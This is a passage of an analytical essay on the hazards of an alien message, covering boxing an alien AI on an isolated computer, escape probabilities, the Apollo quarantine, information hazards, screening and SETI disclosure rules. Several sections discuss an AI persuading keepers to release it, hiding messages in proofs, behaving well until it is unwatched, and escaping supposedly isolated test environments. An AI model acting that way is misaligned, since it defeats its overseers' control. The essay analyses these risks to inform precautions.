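If no information can leave the isolated computer, nobody learns anything from running the program. Hippke and Learned mention in passing that the experiment would have no benefit without a conversation. But useful answers can also influence what people do, and Hippke and Learned expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to persuade or trick its keepers into releasing it.

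Putting the computer on the Moon does little to protect people from the program's answers. Frederick Moxley and Anthony Ricciardi proposed a lunar quarantine in May 2026, but for microbes. EarthSky's *A lunar quarantine facility to protect from alien microbes?* (2026) reports that they want robots on the Moon to examine material from other worlds before any of it comes to Earth. According to a statement from McGill University, where Ricciardi works, they argue that no existing facility on Earth can guarantee containment of an unknown organism after an accident. Distance helps with a rock because researchers can study it on the Moon and send home their measurements, which can't infect anyone. With a talking program, the answers themselves are the danger. They reach Earth by radio in about 1.3 seconds, and destroying the computer with a fusion bomb wouldn't stop an answer it had already sent.

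As a compromise between total silence and free conversation, the keepers could build the box to give only one yes-or-no answer a day. That is 365 bits a year, or about 46 characters of text, so eighty years of answers would fill little more than a page. An AI would find it hard to influence anyone much with so little text, but nobody would learn much from it either.

A better compromise is to let out only answers that the keepers' own software can check. For example, nobody knows how to find the two prime factors of a well-chosen 600-digit number with today's computers, but anyone who has them can check them with one multiplication. Only one pair is correct, so once the keepers fix the order, the program can choose only whether to answer. Mathematical proofs need more care, because a theorem can have many proofs and the choice between them could carry a hidden message. The keepers could keep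 both the proof and the checker sealed inside the box and let out only the checker's verdict that the theorem is true.

Such a box would be very useful to mathematicians, but most of a galactic library would be history, biology, medicine and engineering, which no quick calculation can check. Doctors could test a new drug in trials, but the blueprints for nanobots in Hippke and Learned's example would be much harder to test safely. The dilemma therefore applies to most of what people would want to know, but not all of it.

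### Does a small risk make escape certain?

A constant risk of escape supports Hippke and Learned's claim that the AI will eventually be free. If the risk is *p* in every period, the chance of at least one escape in *n* periods is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 0.1 per cent a month, the chance is about 11 per cent after ten years (120 months) and 70 per cent after a hundred years.

The result depends on what happens to *p*, as the table shows.

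| Risk of escape | After 10 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | If the experiment never ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every month | 11% | 70% | over 99.99% | certain |
| 1% in the first year, then half as much each year | 1.98% | 1.99% | 1.99% | 1.99% |
| 1% in the first year, 1/2% in the second, 1/3% in the third, and so on | 2.9% | 5.1% | 7.2% | certain |

The second row is the earlier example of keepers who learn from experience. Its total stays low because the chance of at least one escape cannot exceed the sum of the yearly chances, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to only 2. In the third row, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so escape is eventually certain, but the sum grows so slowly that the chance of escape would not reach one half for about 10³⁰ years. In general, if each period's risk is below 100 per cent, eventual escape is certain only when the risks add up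 to infinity.

The keepers could also decide beforehand to stop after one month. At the rate in the first row, the risk of escape would then be 0.1 per cent. Hippke and Learned doubt that any government would keep the AI confined forever, since a democracy might have to follow a majority that wanted it released, and dictatorships fall. But a new government could also destroy the computer. If the chance of that is above zero in every period, their reasoning would make destruction certain too. Both can't be certain, because an AI destroyed in its box can't escape, so the risk depends on which comes first. If each month there is a 0.1 per cent chance of escape and a 0.9 per cent chance that somebody permanently ends the experiment, escape comes first in one case in ten.

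The keepers will not know *p* either. They might think there is a nine in ten chance that the program is harmless and would never escape, and a one in ten chance that it is dangerous and has a 0.1 per cent chance of escaping each month. On these estimates, the risk of escape is above zero every month, but the total risk can never exceed 10 per cent. If a century passed without an escape, they could reasonably lower their estimate of the chance that the program is dangerous from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent, but this would be a mistake if the program was written to wait before trying to escape.

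Martin Hellman, a cryptographer at Stanford, made a similar argument about nuclear war. He claimed to prove that a third world war is inevitable on our current path, and concluded that people must change course. Read the same way, Hippke and Learned's argument is a good reason not to leave a dangerous program running indefinitely, but it does not show that every experiment with one will end in escape.

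### The Apollo quarantine

The percentages above are made up, and nobody can measure *p* for an alien program. Past quarantines offer some evidence about how well people contain things. Carrigan compared the problem to handling the first lunar samples, whose quarantine is not a reassuring precedent.

Scientists held a conference in 1964 on whether microbes from the Moon could harm life on Earth. According to *Deccan Herald*, they agreed that a quarantine was necessary but would probably fail. At best it would delay the microbes' escape until somebody found a countermeasure. The historian Dagomar Degroot describes in *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes?* (2023) how NASA nevertheless assured policy makers and an anxious public that its safeguards were impermeable.

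The lunar samples went to the new Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston, where staff handled them in sealed cabinets through built-in gloves. During a rehearsal in March 1969, four months before the first landing, containment failed in every laboratory in the building. After Apollo 11 returned in July, gloves tore, a sample bag leaked, and a steriliser sprayed four people with contaminated liquid. Twenty-four workers came into contact with lunar material and had to go into quarantine. NASA largely hid these failures from the public.

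Any dangerous microbes might have escaped before the rocks reached Houston. The capsule released air on its way down, and the astronauts opened the hatch in the Pacific. NASA had considered keeping the capsule sealed but feared that the crew would suffocate. Its emergency rules also allowed a seriously ill astronaut to leave quarantine for a hospital, even though the illness might have been the kind the quarantine was meant to contain. Degroot concluded that the quarantine looked like a success "only because it was not needed".

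The National Research Council's *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002) had already judged the Apollo quarantine a failure. It partly blamed haste. Planners spent two years designing the laboratory but considered quarantine only in the second. Construction took another year, which left two for hiring and training staff. The staff were also a problem, because many of them, especially the physical scientists, thought the Moon was obviously sterile. They also knew about the gaps in the procedure at sea, so they saw little point in putting up with the inconvenience in Houston, and many breaches went unreported.

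The problem with the staff seems more relevant to an alien program than the torn gloves do. Hippke and Learned think that a message is very unlikely to be harmful, and its keepers would probably think so too. After ten years of interesting conversations without an incident, they might find the security rules as tiresome as the geologists in Houston found theirs. The yearly risk could then rise, instead of halving as in the second row of the table.

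NASA's decision to vent the capsule also supports Hippke and Learned's remark that one can never exclude human error and emotions. Officials accepted a small risk to everyone to avoid an immediate risk to three people they knew. Nobody tricked them into it, and many people would have done the same.

On the other hand, the National Research Council thought that NASA could do much better with samples from Mars, because it would have no astronauts to keep alive, no presidential deadline, and the experience of Apollo. The Council advised keeping the facility as simple as possible, because many of the worst problems in Houston came from an ambitious vacuum cabinet that turned out to be of no particular use. The keepers of a stored message would have the same advantages. They could take as long as they liked to design the system, and rehearse with programs written on Earth.

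### What isolation can do for a program

If a computer has no cable, no radio and no removable disks, a program has few ways to leave it except through the people who read its output. But the people running the computer may be wrong about what it is connected to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) both report that AI test environments believed to be isolated were found in 2026 not to be. Physical separation would be a stricter precaution than relying on software to contain the program, but someone would have to verify it and keep verifying it for as long as the program ran.

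Garrett took a similar view when he spoke to Cooper in January 2026. He thought researchers might be able to study a download under quarantine, with no outside network connections. But if it came from a very advanced civilisation, nobody could know what it was capable of, and there would "probably always be a risk of external connections being made". He did not say how large the risk would be.

Quarantine can also end because the keepers decide to lift it. By the last Apollo landing in 1972, according to Scientific American, crews went into quarantine only before launch, because it had become clear that the Moon was lifeless. NASA's scientists had exposed plants and animals to Moon dust and found no sign of a lunar organism. The keepers of an alien AI would have no such test. A program that talks to people can adjust its behaviour to what they tell it, as Lemarchand's proposed software is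 meant to do, whereas a microbe in a sealed cabinet behaves much the same whether or not anyone is watching. The keepers would therefore learn less about what the program would do outside from fifty years of good behaviour in the box than NASA learned about Moon dust from a few months of tests.

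## Can a message do harm through its meaning alone?

Even if the receivers decode a message perfectly with their own software and run no code from it, the text can still frighten people, change what they believe or teach them to make something dangerous. But a printed text can't adapt to its reader, as a program confined to an isolated computer can.

*Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading, or potentially spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom left out false information because many of the ways it does harm are obvious. This is a large omission for a message from space, whose readers may not know which parts are true.

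One of Bostrom's examples makes the omission smaller. A man called Bob follows every instruction in a certain scripture, and one line he hasn't read yet is an instruction to drink sea water. The advice is bad, but it is true that the scripture contains it, and learning this truth harms Bob. In the same way, it would be true that aliens had sent a certain sentence even if the sentence was false.

### A threat to blow up the Sun

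Hippke and Learned think that a threat to make the Sun explode tomorrow could cause panic whether or not it was true. To reassure people, physicists could point out that a star normally needs about eight times the Sun's mass to explode as a supernova. They could add that senders 50 light years away would have had to dispatch both the message and whatever would set off the explosion at least 50 years earlier. But these points would not rule out the threat, because it implies a technology that nobody on Earth understands.

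If the threat were true, nearly all the harm would come from the explosion rather than from the news of it. Bostrom illustrates this distinction with a dying mother whose son is at war. One risk is that her son is killed, and another is that she learns of his death from a letter before she dies. He calls the second a disappointment hazard, the risk that bad news makes people suffer. If people could still prevent the disaster, a warning would be worth the distress it caused.

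### What studies of public reaction measured

Hippke and Learned give no evidence that people would panic, and what evidence exists concerns news of a discovery. In *How Will We React to the Discovery of Extraterrestrial Life?*, Kwon, Bercovici and colleagues (2018) used software that counts how many words in a text express positive or negative feelings.

| Who wrote the text | Number of texts | Positive words | Negative words |
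|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists, on three discoveries that hinted at alien life | 15 | 1.33% | 0.50% |
| Americans imagining their own reaction to alien microbes | 501 | 5.14% | 1.32% |
| Americans imagining humanity's reaction to alien microbes | 501 | 3.81% | 2.97% |
| Americans who had read a 1996 article on possible fossil microbes from Mars | 256 | 4.69% | 0.52% |
| Americans who had read an article on a synthetic cell | 249 | 5.10% | 2.01% |

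People expected humanity to take the news worse than they would, which might partly explain why predictions of panic are so common. Words about reward outnumbered words about risk in every group.

Kwon and colleagues report one exception, concluding that the people who imagined a discovery saw more risk than reward. These people also rated two statements, that they would be concerned about risks (average 4.00) and that they would be excited about rewards (2.52). But the paper gives the scale as 1 for "strongly agree" to 7 for "strongly disagree", so the lower average means stronger agreement, and either the scale description or the conclusion is the wrong way round.

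These participants were all Americans recruited online, and the researchers asked them about microbial life. A follow-up with about 2,000 people in Britain, Australia, Canada, Mexico and Spain also asked about intelligent life. According to ASU Now's *Earth to aliens* (2019), the preliminary responses were again mostly positive, though British participants considered contact with intelligent beings somewhat risky.

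In a study closer to the case of a message, Douglas Vakoch and Yuh-shiow Lee surveyed American and Chinese students to see whether traits such as religious belief, optimism and alienation predicted their beliefs about extraterrestrials (*How Would Humans React to Extraterrestrials?*, The New Republic). *From Extraterrestrial Microbes to Alien Intelligence* (2025) argues that fears of mass panic are unfounded, but it calls direct research on reactions to intelligent contact "remarkably limited".

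None of this work tested hostile content. Michael Varnum, the senior author of the 2018 study, told Scientific American (*Is Humanity Ready for the Discovery of Alien Life?*) that he wasn't claiming people would be happy to hear that alien warships were on their way. Someone who enjoys reading about a fossil microbe might react differently to a threat against the Sun.

### Ideas that convert or demoralise

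In 1856 and 1857, many Xhosa people in southern Africa killed their cattle and destroyed their grain because a young prophetess had promised that the dead would rise and bring new herds. Centauri Dreams' *Cultural Diffusion and SETI* (2013) reports that a hundred thousand people began to starve while they waited. It describes a talk that used the episode as a warning about contact with aliens.

Bostrom uses the term "ideological hazard" for the risk that an idea combines with people's existing beliefs and institutions to produce harm that nobody intended. Caleb Scharf, an astrophysicist writing in Nautilus, imagines a similar case in which people mistake a philosophical remark from space for a religious revelation and fight over it.

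The Xhosa are an imperfect precedent, because they were losing a long war against colonists and an imported disease was already killing their cattle. A radio message wouldn't bring either threat with it. Scharf himself suggests that people may have some natural immunity, since they have survived learning that the Earth isn't the centre of the universe.

A message might also demoralise its readers through accurate history alone. Suppose it recorded a thousand civilisations that all died out within 500 years of inventing radio. Some readers would look for a way to avoid the same fate, but others might stop planning for the future. Bostrom calls this a mindset hazard, the risk that knowledge changes people's basic attitude for the worse.

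### Instructions and discoveries

Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, where the danger lies in specific details such as the genome of a deadly virus, from idea hazards, where a general idea is enough. He notes that sometimes it is enough to know that a thing is possible. A distant sender would find it hard to design a virus for people it had never examined. A bomb would be easier to design, because physics is the same everywhere. Censors could remove the blueprint, but a good laboratory might still learn where to look from one remaining sentence about which reaction releases the energy.

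A message could do harm even if its sender meant well. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Malware from Space* (2018) pointed out that aliens could share the answers to hard mathematical problems, such as how to find the prime factors of large numbers quickly. Much of the encryption that protects banking and trade depends on nobody being able to do this. The sealed box described in the previous section, which lets out only verified mathematics, could therefore release something very damaging. Engineers have begun to replace the vulnerable encryption, but anyone who had stored intercepted messages that used it could still read them.

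New knowledge can upset a military balance even if every country receives it on the same day. Bostrom mentions weapons that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. The United States relies so heavily on electronics that effective pulse weapons would help its adversaries more than they would help it. For the Americans, a message explaining how to build them cheaply would be an enemy hazard, the risk that an opponent grows stronger by learning something. It would also be a development hazard, the risk that progress creates a dangerous capability, whoever the current rivals are.

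### A message nobody can explain

Unlike the readers in the earlier examples, those in Stanisław Lem's novel *His Master's Voice* (1968) never find out what they are reading. American scientists at a secret desert laboratory study a repeating stream of neutrinos, particles that pass through almost anything. A small part of the stream lets them work out how to make a strange substance, but they can't tell whether the senders wanted them to.

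Two of the scientists then discover an effect that seems able to move a nuclear explosion instantly to a distant place. They keep it secret while they test it, and find it too inaccurate to use as a weapon. Anyone certifying the signal would have had to call it dangerous before those tests and could have worried less afterwards, although the signal had not changed. The scientists also cannot agree on whether the signal is a message.

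### The screener is the first reader

Somebody or something has to understand a text to judge whether it is harmful. Software can check that a picture has the right number of squares without understanding the picture. It can also measure flicker, like that of the cartoon explosion that sent 685 children to hospital in Japan in 1997. But it would have to understand chemistry to tell a recipe for a medicine from a recipe for a poison.

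The screener is therefore the first reader, and how much this matters depends on the kind of harm. A chemist who recognises the recipe for a nerve gas is not hurt by reading it, though one more person then knows it. A text that converts its readers would also convert the screener, who would then approve it, believing this was right.

A dozen volunteers could read the message first, while colleagues who haven't read it watch them for changes and can overrule them. This limits how many people a harmful text can reach at the start. But the panel can't show how millions would react, because some reactions depend on what people expect others to do. In a bank run, for instance, people withdraw their money because they expect others to withdraw theirs.

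What readers learn may also put them in danger, which Bostrom calls a knowing-too-much hazard. When Stalin's wife was found dead in 1932, apparently by suicide, officials attributed her death to appendicitis. Two doctors who had refused to sign the false certificate were later condemned to death in a supposedly unrelated trial.

If each reader sees only one page, nobody takes in the whole text, so they can miss harmful content that is spread across several pages. A recipe for gunpowder, for example, could be split into one page on purifying saltpetre, one on sulphur, one on charcoal, and one that lists three percentages without naming the ingredients. Four sensible readers, each seeing one of these pages, would pass them all.

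Checking combinations of pages quickly becomes hopeless. A thousand pages form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Anyone who checks a combination has to read it. They would also need the earlier lessons to understand the later ones, as with the toy message that introduced ★.

Reading only a fragment can also make a harmless text look dangerous. Scharf imagines a signal that people translate as "You Are All Going To Die", although its senders meant to express fellow feeling. Someone who read only that sentence would raise the alarm, even if the next page continued "and so are we". Bostrom notes that partial information is sometimes the danger, in which case the best response may be to provide more.

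**A machine that reports only "safe" or "unsafe".** Scharf proposes a "planetary firewall", an automatic system that would take over the search for aliens and give people only sanitised results. He admits the idea is highly speculative. A smaller version would read each passage and output only a one-word verdict, so no one would have to read anything dangerous.

If a message has 100,000 passages, 100 of them harmful, and a machine classifies 99 per cent of each kind correctly, it will withhold 99 harmful passages and 999 harmless ones. About nine in ten of the withheld passages will therefore be harmless, and one harmful passage will be labelled "safe". Nobody could establish that the machine was 99 per cent accurate without comparing its classifications with the judgements of people who had read similar passages. An AI's interpretation of an alien text may also be wrong even when it reads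 fluently.

Experiments can expose a false claim about physics without anyone having to trust the sender. Garrett suggests using them to choose between rival interpretations, but warns that the tests might take years. Experiments can't establish the senders' intentions, and a claim that passes may still be harmful. Testing a recipe for an organism requires making the organism, which is how the virus escapes in *Pluribus*. A fast method for factoring would pass its test in seconds, and could then be used to break encryption that relies on factoring being difficult.

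### Misreading a harmless message

Garrett thinks the more immediate danger is that people will misread a harmless message. The five amino acids in A Sign in Space could be a greeting, but someone might just as easily read them as a list of ingredients and start combining them. Garrett expects that after a real detection, invented decodings would spread faster than careful analysis could refute them, and competition to exploit the content would reward whoever published first.

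Garrett considers Bostrom's typology "a more proportionate frame" than a presumption that people should leave a message unread. Asking which kind of harm a passage might do is useful, because a frightening sentence and a bomb design call for different precautions. But the typology doesn't fit Garrett's main concern very well, since a misreading is false information, which Bostrom excluded from his definition. Bostrom also did not try to determine how common or serious the hazards are, so his categories alone can't show which precautions are proportionate.

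Garrett also points to the rules for dual-use research, which is work that could serve harmful as well as beneficial purposes. Reviewers consider, among other things, the evidence, how risks are managed and whether the precautions are proportionate. They can do this before an experiment begins because scientists tell them what it is for, but they would have to read an alien text before they could assess it.

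The two dangers also require opposite precautions. The best protection against a misreading is to let many independent readers examine the text and point out each other's mistakes, but with a bomb design, each additional reader adds to the risk. The receivers would have to decide how many people to show the message to before they knew which danger they faced.

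## Could a dangerous message be kept secret or destroyed?

The receivers can choose how many people see a message only if nobody else can record it. Hippke and Learned think people might contain or even destroy a message that arrives once, at one place, but they call containment impossible if it arrives repeatedly, perhaps even at amateurs' antennas. By their account, then, the risk-averse can choose to destroy a message only if the signal doesn't repeat.

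### How many telescopes are in the beam

In his estimate of the odds against a virus from space, Leech assumed a beam only 0.007 degrees wide. Even a beam that narrow could not single out one observatory from 50 light years away, because it spreads as it travels. Its width on arrival is roughly the distance multiplied by the angle in radians. The angle is 0.000122 radians and the distance is about 3.16 million astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), so the beam would be about 390 units across when it reached us. The orbit of Neptune, the outermost planet, is only about 60 units across.

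Every suitable telescope on the side of the Earth facing the source can record such a signal. If the signal lasts a day, most of the others can record it too as the Earth rotates.

A sender could hardly aim a signal at a single observatory, so if only one picks it up, probably no other was looking. The angle of a beam is roughly the wavelength divided by the diameter of the dish. A sender 50 light years away, transmitting at a wavelength of 21 centimetres, would need a dish nearly eight million kilometres wide, or twenty times the distance to the Moon, to cover only the Earth. An infrared laser would need a mirror about 37 kilometres wide, and its light would still fall on half the planet.

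### A signal that arrives once

A single telescope recorded the "Wow!" signal, for 72 seconds. At the rate Carrigan assumed, a burst of that length could carry 900 kilobytes, enough for several copies of CosmicOS or for the seed AI of a few hundred kilobytes that Turchin imagines. A gigabyte would take 22 hours, and most telescopes would lose the source long before the end. A team that wanted the whole message would need colleagues on other continents, so one observatory is less likely to have the only copy of a larger message.

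A team with the only copy of a short message can delete the file, but it can't easily know that no other copy exists. In Space.com's *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI, deepfakes* (2026), Garrett predicts that the discoverer will probably be someone who is looking for something else in astronomical data and finds an anomaly. A second recording could sit in another archive for years until somebody found it by accident in the same way. The sender may also repeat the message. Turchin's attacker does so at least once a year, so deletion would gain very little time.

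The team would also have to act before it knew much. Garrett expects scientists to recognise content only gradually. In the early stages nobody would have a reason to delete anything, and at each stage the team would normally send the data to more people. A 900-kilobyte file is small enough to email. After a deletion, nobody could check whether the team had destroyed a weapon, a greeting or satellite interference.

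### A signal that keeps arriving

Astronomers who find a repeating signal have to share its position and frequency with another observatory to confirm it, because one observatory can't easily rule out interference from its own surroundings. Anyone who learns the position and frequency and has a good enough receiver can record the signal. Garrett concludes that in most realistic cases the raw data, or the means of obtaining them, will be widely available before anyone understands the content.

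Wright, Haramia and Swiney (2022) explain in *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* that a known signal can be received without a large observatory. Large radio telescopes are expensive because they can point almost anywhere and cover a huge range of frequencies. A dish for one known signal needs only a single narrowband receiver and a single motor to follow the source across the sky. Wright and colleagues put the cost at tens of thousands to millions of dollars, depending on the signal.

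If the signal is faint, the owners of satellite dishes could combine them. Together, 400 five-metre dishes collect as much signal as one 100-metre dish. All this would look like ordinary radio astronomy or satellite communication from the outside, so a government could hardly prevent it without shutting down both.

The largest observatories might still be the only ones able to read the content for a while if it were much fainter than the tone that revealed the signal. Wright and colleagues think it unlikely that a signal would happen to be strong enough for large dishes and too weak for small ones. This seems more likely for the content than for the signal as a whole, because reading a transmission generally takes more sensitivity than detecting it. Laser pulses lasting a few nanoseconds would also favour a few observatories, because suitable detectors are harder to buy. But if the transmission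 continued, other observatories could build the equipment they lacked.

### What the rules ask of discoverers

The SETI community's rules make a message harder to hide or destroy. According to Cooper (2025) in *New SETI Protocols*, the former American diplomat Michael Michaud compiled the first version, and the International Academy of Astronautics adopted it in 1989. Under this declaration, discoverers should check a signal with other researchers before announcing anything, then spread the news "promptly, openly, and widely". They should also give the recordings to other scientists for further analysis, according to a passage that Hippke and Learned quote. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) recount in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* that the Academy's SETI committee adopted a shorter version in 2010 that kept these core aims.

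In the current version, dated 1 June 2026, the International Academy of Astronautics asks discoverers to publish a peer-reviewed report with the underlying data and "any detected information content". It also asks them to store the data in at least two repositories in different places, in a form that other scientists can use. They don't have to disclose anything until they have confirmed the signal.

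The declaration contains no decontamination step to protect people from the data, so Garrett's remark to Cooper that the draft did not expressly address the risk still applies. The draft's call for safe handling of data, which the Academy kept, and the request that discoverers protect the evidence with "tamper-proof records, and precautionary protocols" both appear in passages about preserving the evidence. Their natural meaning is that scientists should protect the data from loss and tampering, though the Academy doesn't define precautionary protocols. Deleting a frightening message would therefore break the rules, and publishing a confirmed message, including any program in it, would comply with them.

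Nobody has to follow the protocols, however. "We can't enforce anything," Garrett told Cooper. The drafters decided against having institutions sign the text, because they wanted it to represent the best practice of the whole community. It is less clear how much of the community helped to write it. A press release from the International Academy of Astronautics (2026) says more than 350 researchers and practitioners were involved, but according to Garrett and colleagues, they invited roughly that many people to comment on the August 2025 draft, and 30 replied. The committee then approved the final text with what *A new version of the SETI protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2026) describes as a very high approval rate among voters. Many astronomers outside SETI have never read any version.

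### How well astronomers keep secrets

In December 2020, *The Guardian* reported blc1, a narrowband candidate signal from the direction of Proxima Centauri, while the Breakthrough Listen team was still analysing it and about ten months before the results appeared in *Nature Astronomy*. In 1997, news of a candidate signal at the SETI Institute reached the press within 24 hours, before astronomers had traced it to SOHO, a spacecraft that observes the Sun. Garrett told Space.com that even small groups find such discoveries hard to keep secret.

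These cases are weaker evidence than they look. The astronomers intended to publish eventually and faced no serious penalty for talking, and a list of famous leaks leaves out the secrets that people kept. Wright and colleagues cite a mathematical model by the physicist David Grimes to show that information is hard to keep secret for more than a few years, but the model implies that small groups can keep secrets for much longer. From three exposed scandals, Grimes estimated that about four insiders in a million give a secret away each year. At that rate, 125 people would have a 95 per cent chance of keeping one for a century. Cooper points out that the SETI rules lead to sharing only if civilians make the discovery, and a small military team with a recording of a single burst might well keep quiet.

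Insiders can't keep a repeating signal secret, however loyal they are, because an outsider can find it independently. A leak also does more damage than it would with other secrets, because anyone who learns where the signal comes from can look for it. *The Guardian* didn't publish the blc1 recording, but it named the star. If the signal had come from that star and had still been arriving, other observatories would have known where to point their dishes.

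### Monopoly or openness

Some governments might want to keep a message to themselves for reasons unrelated to safety. Kenneth Wisian, a geophysicist and retired US Air Force general, and John Traphagan argued in the journal *Space Policy* in 2020 that states might fight for sole access to an alien civilisation's knowledge. Wisian summarised the article in *On SETI, International Law, and Realpolitik* (2020), where he supposes that only a dozen or so facilities in the world could handle interstellar communications. That is fewer than the number of important sites American and allied forces decided to destroy in Iraq, so a superpower might think it could protect its own access and cut off everyone else's. Even if mistaken, that belief would be enough to start a conflict.

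According to Wright and colleagues, the article recommended that observatories have security like that at nuclear power stations and biological warfare laboratories. In his summary, Wisian instead emphasises binding treaties and jointly run observatories whose data no partner country could interrupt. He was more interested in preventing any single state from keeping a message secret than in secrecy itself.

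Wright and colleagues reply that there are a huge number of possible dishes, not just a dozen facilities. They add that the long wait for each reply would give rival states time to build receivers. New knowledge would also be of little use to people without the background to apply it, just as medieval scholars could have done nothing with a textbook on nuclear weapons.

Wright and his colleagues agree that governments might wrongly believe in a monopoly, so they oppose fortifying observatories. Guards and locked archives would suggest that somebody had found something. Wright also said in The Planetary Society's *The Geopolitics of a Successful SETI Detection* (2022) that radio astronomy as we know it would not survive such security, since its facilities are open to researchers from all over the world. He and his colleagues would prefer observatories to publish raw data as soon as possible,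 as Breakthrough Listen largely does, so that others would notice if one stopped. They cite as a precedent the Antarctic Treaty, which lets member countries send observers to inspect any station at any time.

This is a good case against the possibility of a monopoly, but it concerns war between states and doesn't consider harmful content. Some of its reassurances don't apply to that danger. The medieval scholars needed to understand their textbook before they could use it, whereas people can run an embedded program without understanding it. Slow replies offer no protection if everything dangerous is in the first transmission. Cheap dishes would prevent a quarantine as well as a monopoly, because many people could receive the message.

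Garrett also favours openness and thinks secrecy is riskier than disclosure. But he argues that the earlier debate was about who would control a conversation, whereas the competition over a message full of information would be to decode and use it first. He also thinks it is a mistake to consider only states. Large companies have the computers, AI and signal-processing expertise, and some have their own networks of ground stations. They could receive and decode a message alone, with no obligation to tell anyone. The organisers of A Sign in Space took steps to pre-empt commercial interest even though their message was simulated.

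Garrett infers all this from incentives and doesn't claim that any company has such plans. His argument is particularly worrying if the message contains an AI, because the companies that build the largest AI models already own the kind of hardware a large alien AI would need.

He adds that publication is irreversible because nobody can recall the content once people have copied it widely. The decision to release it may come before anyone properly understands its value or hazards.

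### One careful group is not enough

Suppose a message contains a dangerous program that will escape if anyone runs it without proper isolation. If *N* groups have the message and each has the same independent chance *q* of making that mistake, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ. The same formula applies to repeated months in a sealed box, where *N* is the number of months instead of groups.

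| Number of groups | If each has a 0.1% chance | If each has a 1% chance | If each has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

With a thousand groups, each would have to keep its own risk below about one in 100,000 for the total risk to stay below one per cent.

Real groups would differ in how careful they were, and the most reckless one would affect the total risk most. If 99 groups each have a risk of 0.01 per cent and one has a risk of 50 per cent, the total is about 50.5 per cent. If the 99 were perfectly careful, the total would still be 50 per cent.

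The size of the program affects how many groups could run it. Millions of people could run a four-gigabyte program on a laptop, but far fewer organisations have the equipment to run a one-terabyte program.

The groups wouldn't be fully independent either. If one of them caused a visible disaster, the others would probably stop, but the program would already have escaped. If one reported a delightful conversation, the others might relax. Bostrom and his Oxford colleagues Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem, which they called the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many groups can act alone, the first to act is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger, even if all of them mean well. They suggested, as one remedy, that each group hold back unless most of the others agree, but this again works only among groups that accept the rule.

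Destroying the message has the same weakness. If 100 groups have copies and each has a 99 per cent chance of deleting all of its own, the chance that no copy survives is 37 per cent. If the signal repeats, someone could record it again even after every copy is deleted.

### Delayed and staged release

Cooper reports that some SETI researchers have suggested keeping a signal's coordinates secret even after it is confirmed. They want to prevent unauthorised replies, but this would also limit who could record a message. Cooper objects that secrecy goes against the declaration's commitment to transparency. It would also prevent outsiders from checking the discovery. John Gertz, quoted by Wright and colleagues, thinks the coordinates would be difficult to hide in Western democracies anyway, because many telescopes would help confirm the signal.

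Under a less secretive plan, astronomers could publish averaged data, which would reveal the transmitter but not the message, and release the full recording after a review. Garrett asks whether confirming a signal and deciding how to handle its content should be separate decisions, and how to separate them without giving up openness, but he offers no procedure.

One objection to withholding the message for review is that anyone who read the announcement could record it from the sky. A review would delay the scientists who had agreed to wait, while states and companies that hadn't agreed kept working on the message. Meanwhile, the public would hear mostly from people who had made up decodings. And if the reviewers kept the recording from independent experts, they would lose the help of some of the people most likely to notice a danger.

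A short delay could still be useful if the reviewers used it to make the recording safer to use. They could publish it with a decoder they had proved sound, a list of the parts that look like programs, and an interpreter that runs those programs without access to anything else. Groups in a hurry would have a reason to use these tools, since writing their own would take longer. If this cut the risk for each of 100 groups from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the combined risk would fall from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent. The tools would help much less if even one group connected the program to the internet instead.

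## How likely is a harmful message, and does reading it require certainty?

The percentages in the previous section apply only if the message contains a dangerous program. How likely that is depends on who sends messages between the stars, and why. Nobody has met a sender, so people argue from evolution, the resources required and the silence so far.

### Why hostile messages might be common

Turchin compares hostile messages to viruses. A civilisation captured by an alien program would use most of its energy to send out copies of that program. People on Earth spend less than a million dollars, about a hundred-millionth of their resources, on messages to the stars, and Turchin doubts that more advanced civilisations would spend a much larger share. He concludes that one captured civilisation sends as many signals as ten million free ones.

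The share of signals that are hostile also depends on how many civilisations are captured, which cannot be inferred from the ratio. If one in a thousand is captured, 99.99 per cent of signals are hostile. The share falls to half if one in ten million is captured, and to about one per cent if one in a billion is. It is also possible that none are captured, in which case the ratio doesn't matter.

Turchin replies that an attack has to start only once. The first sender might want to remove rivals, prepare a base for its spacecraft or transmit copies of its own minds, or the attack might begin by accident, when a research program meant to report back to its makers mutates. If civilisations are 100 million light years apart, a message first sent five billion years ago could have passed through 50 generations. But Turchin thinks civilisations are vulnerable only between building radio telescopes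 and building their own AI, perhaps a few decades. A transmitter might therefore have to repeat its message for millions of years before a vulnerable civilisation was listening.

He admits that the right combination of conditions is "not very probable" and that the overall risk may be minor. His stronger claim is that if astronomers find a signal, there is a significant chance it carries a hostile AI.

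That claim also requires signals to travel well ahead of spacecraft. Suppose a civilisation starts sending ships and signals in all directions at once. If the ships travel at half the speed of light, they have reached only an eighth of the volume the signals have reached, because volume grows with the cube of distance. People in the other seven-eighths can receive a message but not yet a visit. That share falls to 27 per cent if the ships travel at 90 per cent of the speed of light, and to 3 per cent if they travel at 99 per cent. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, assume that travel near the speed of light is possible, which weakens the case for a hostile message. They also give reasons why a real expansion might be slower.

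They still consider a hostile message much more likely than an invasion, which they give a chance of about one in 40 million this century. By contrast, John Billingham and James Benford's paper *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging'* (2011) opposes transmissions from Earth and recommends listening instead because it has "no innate risk".

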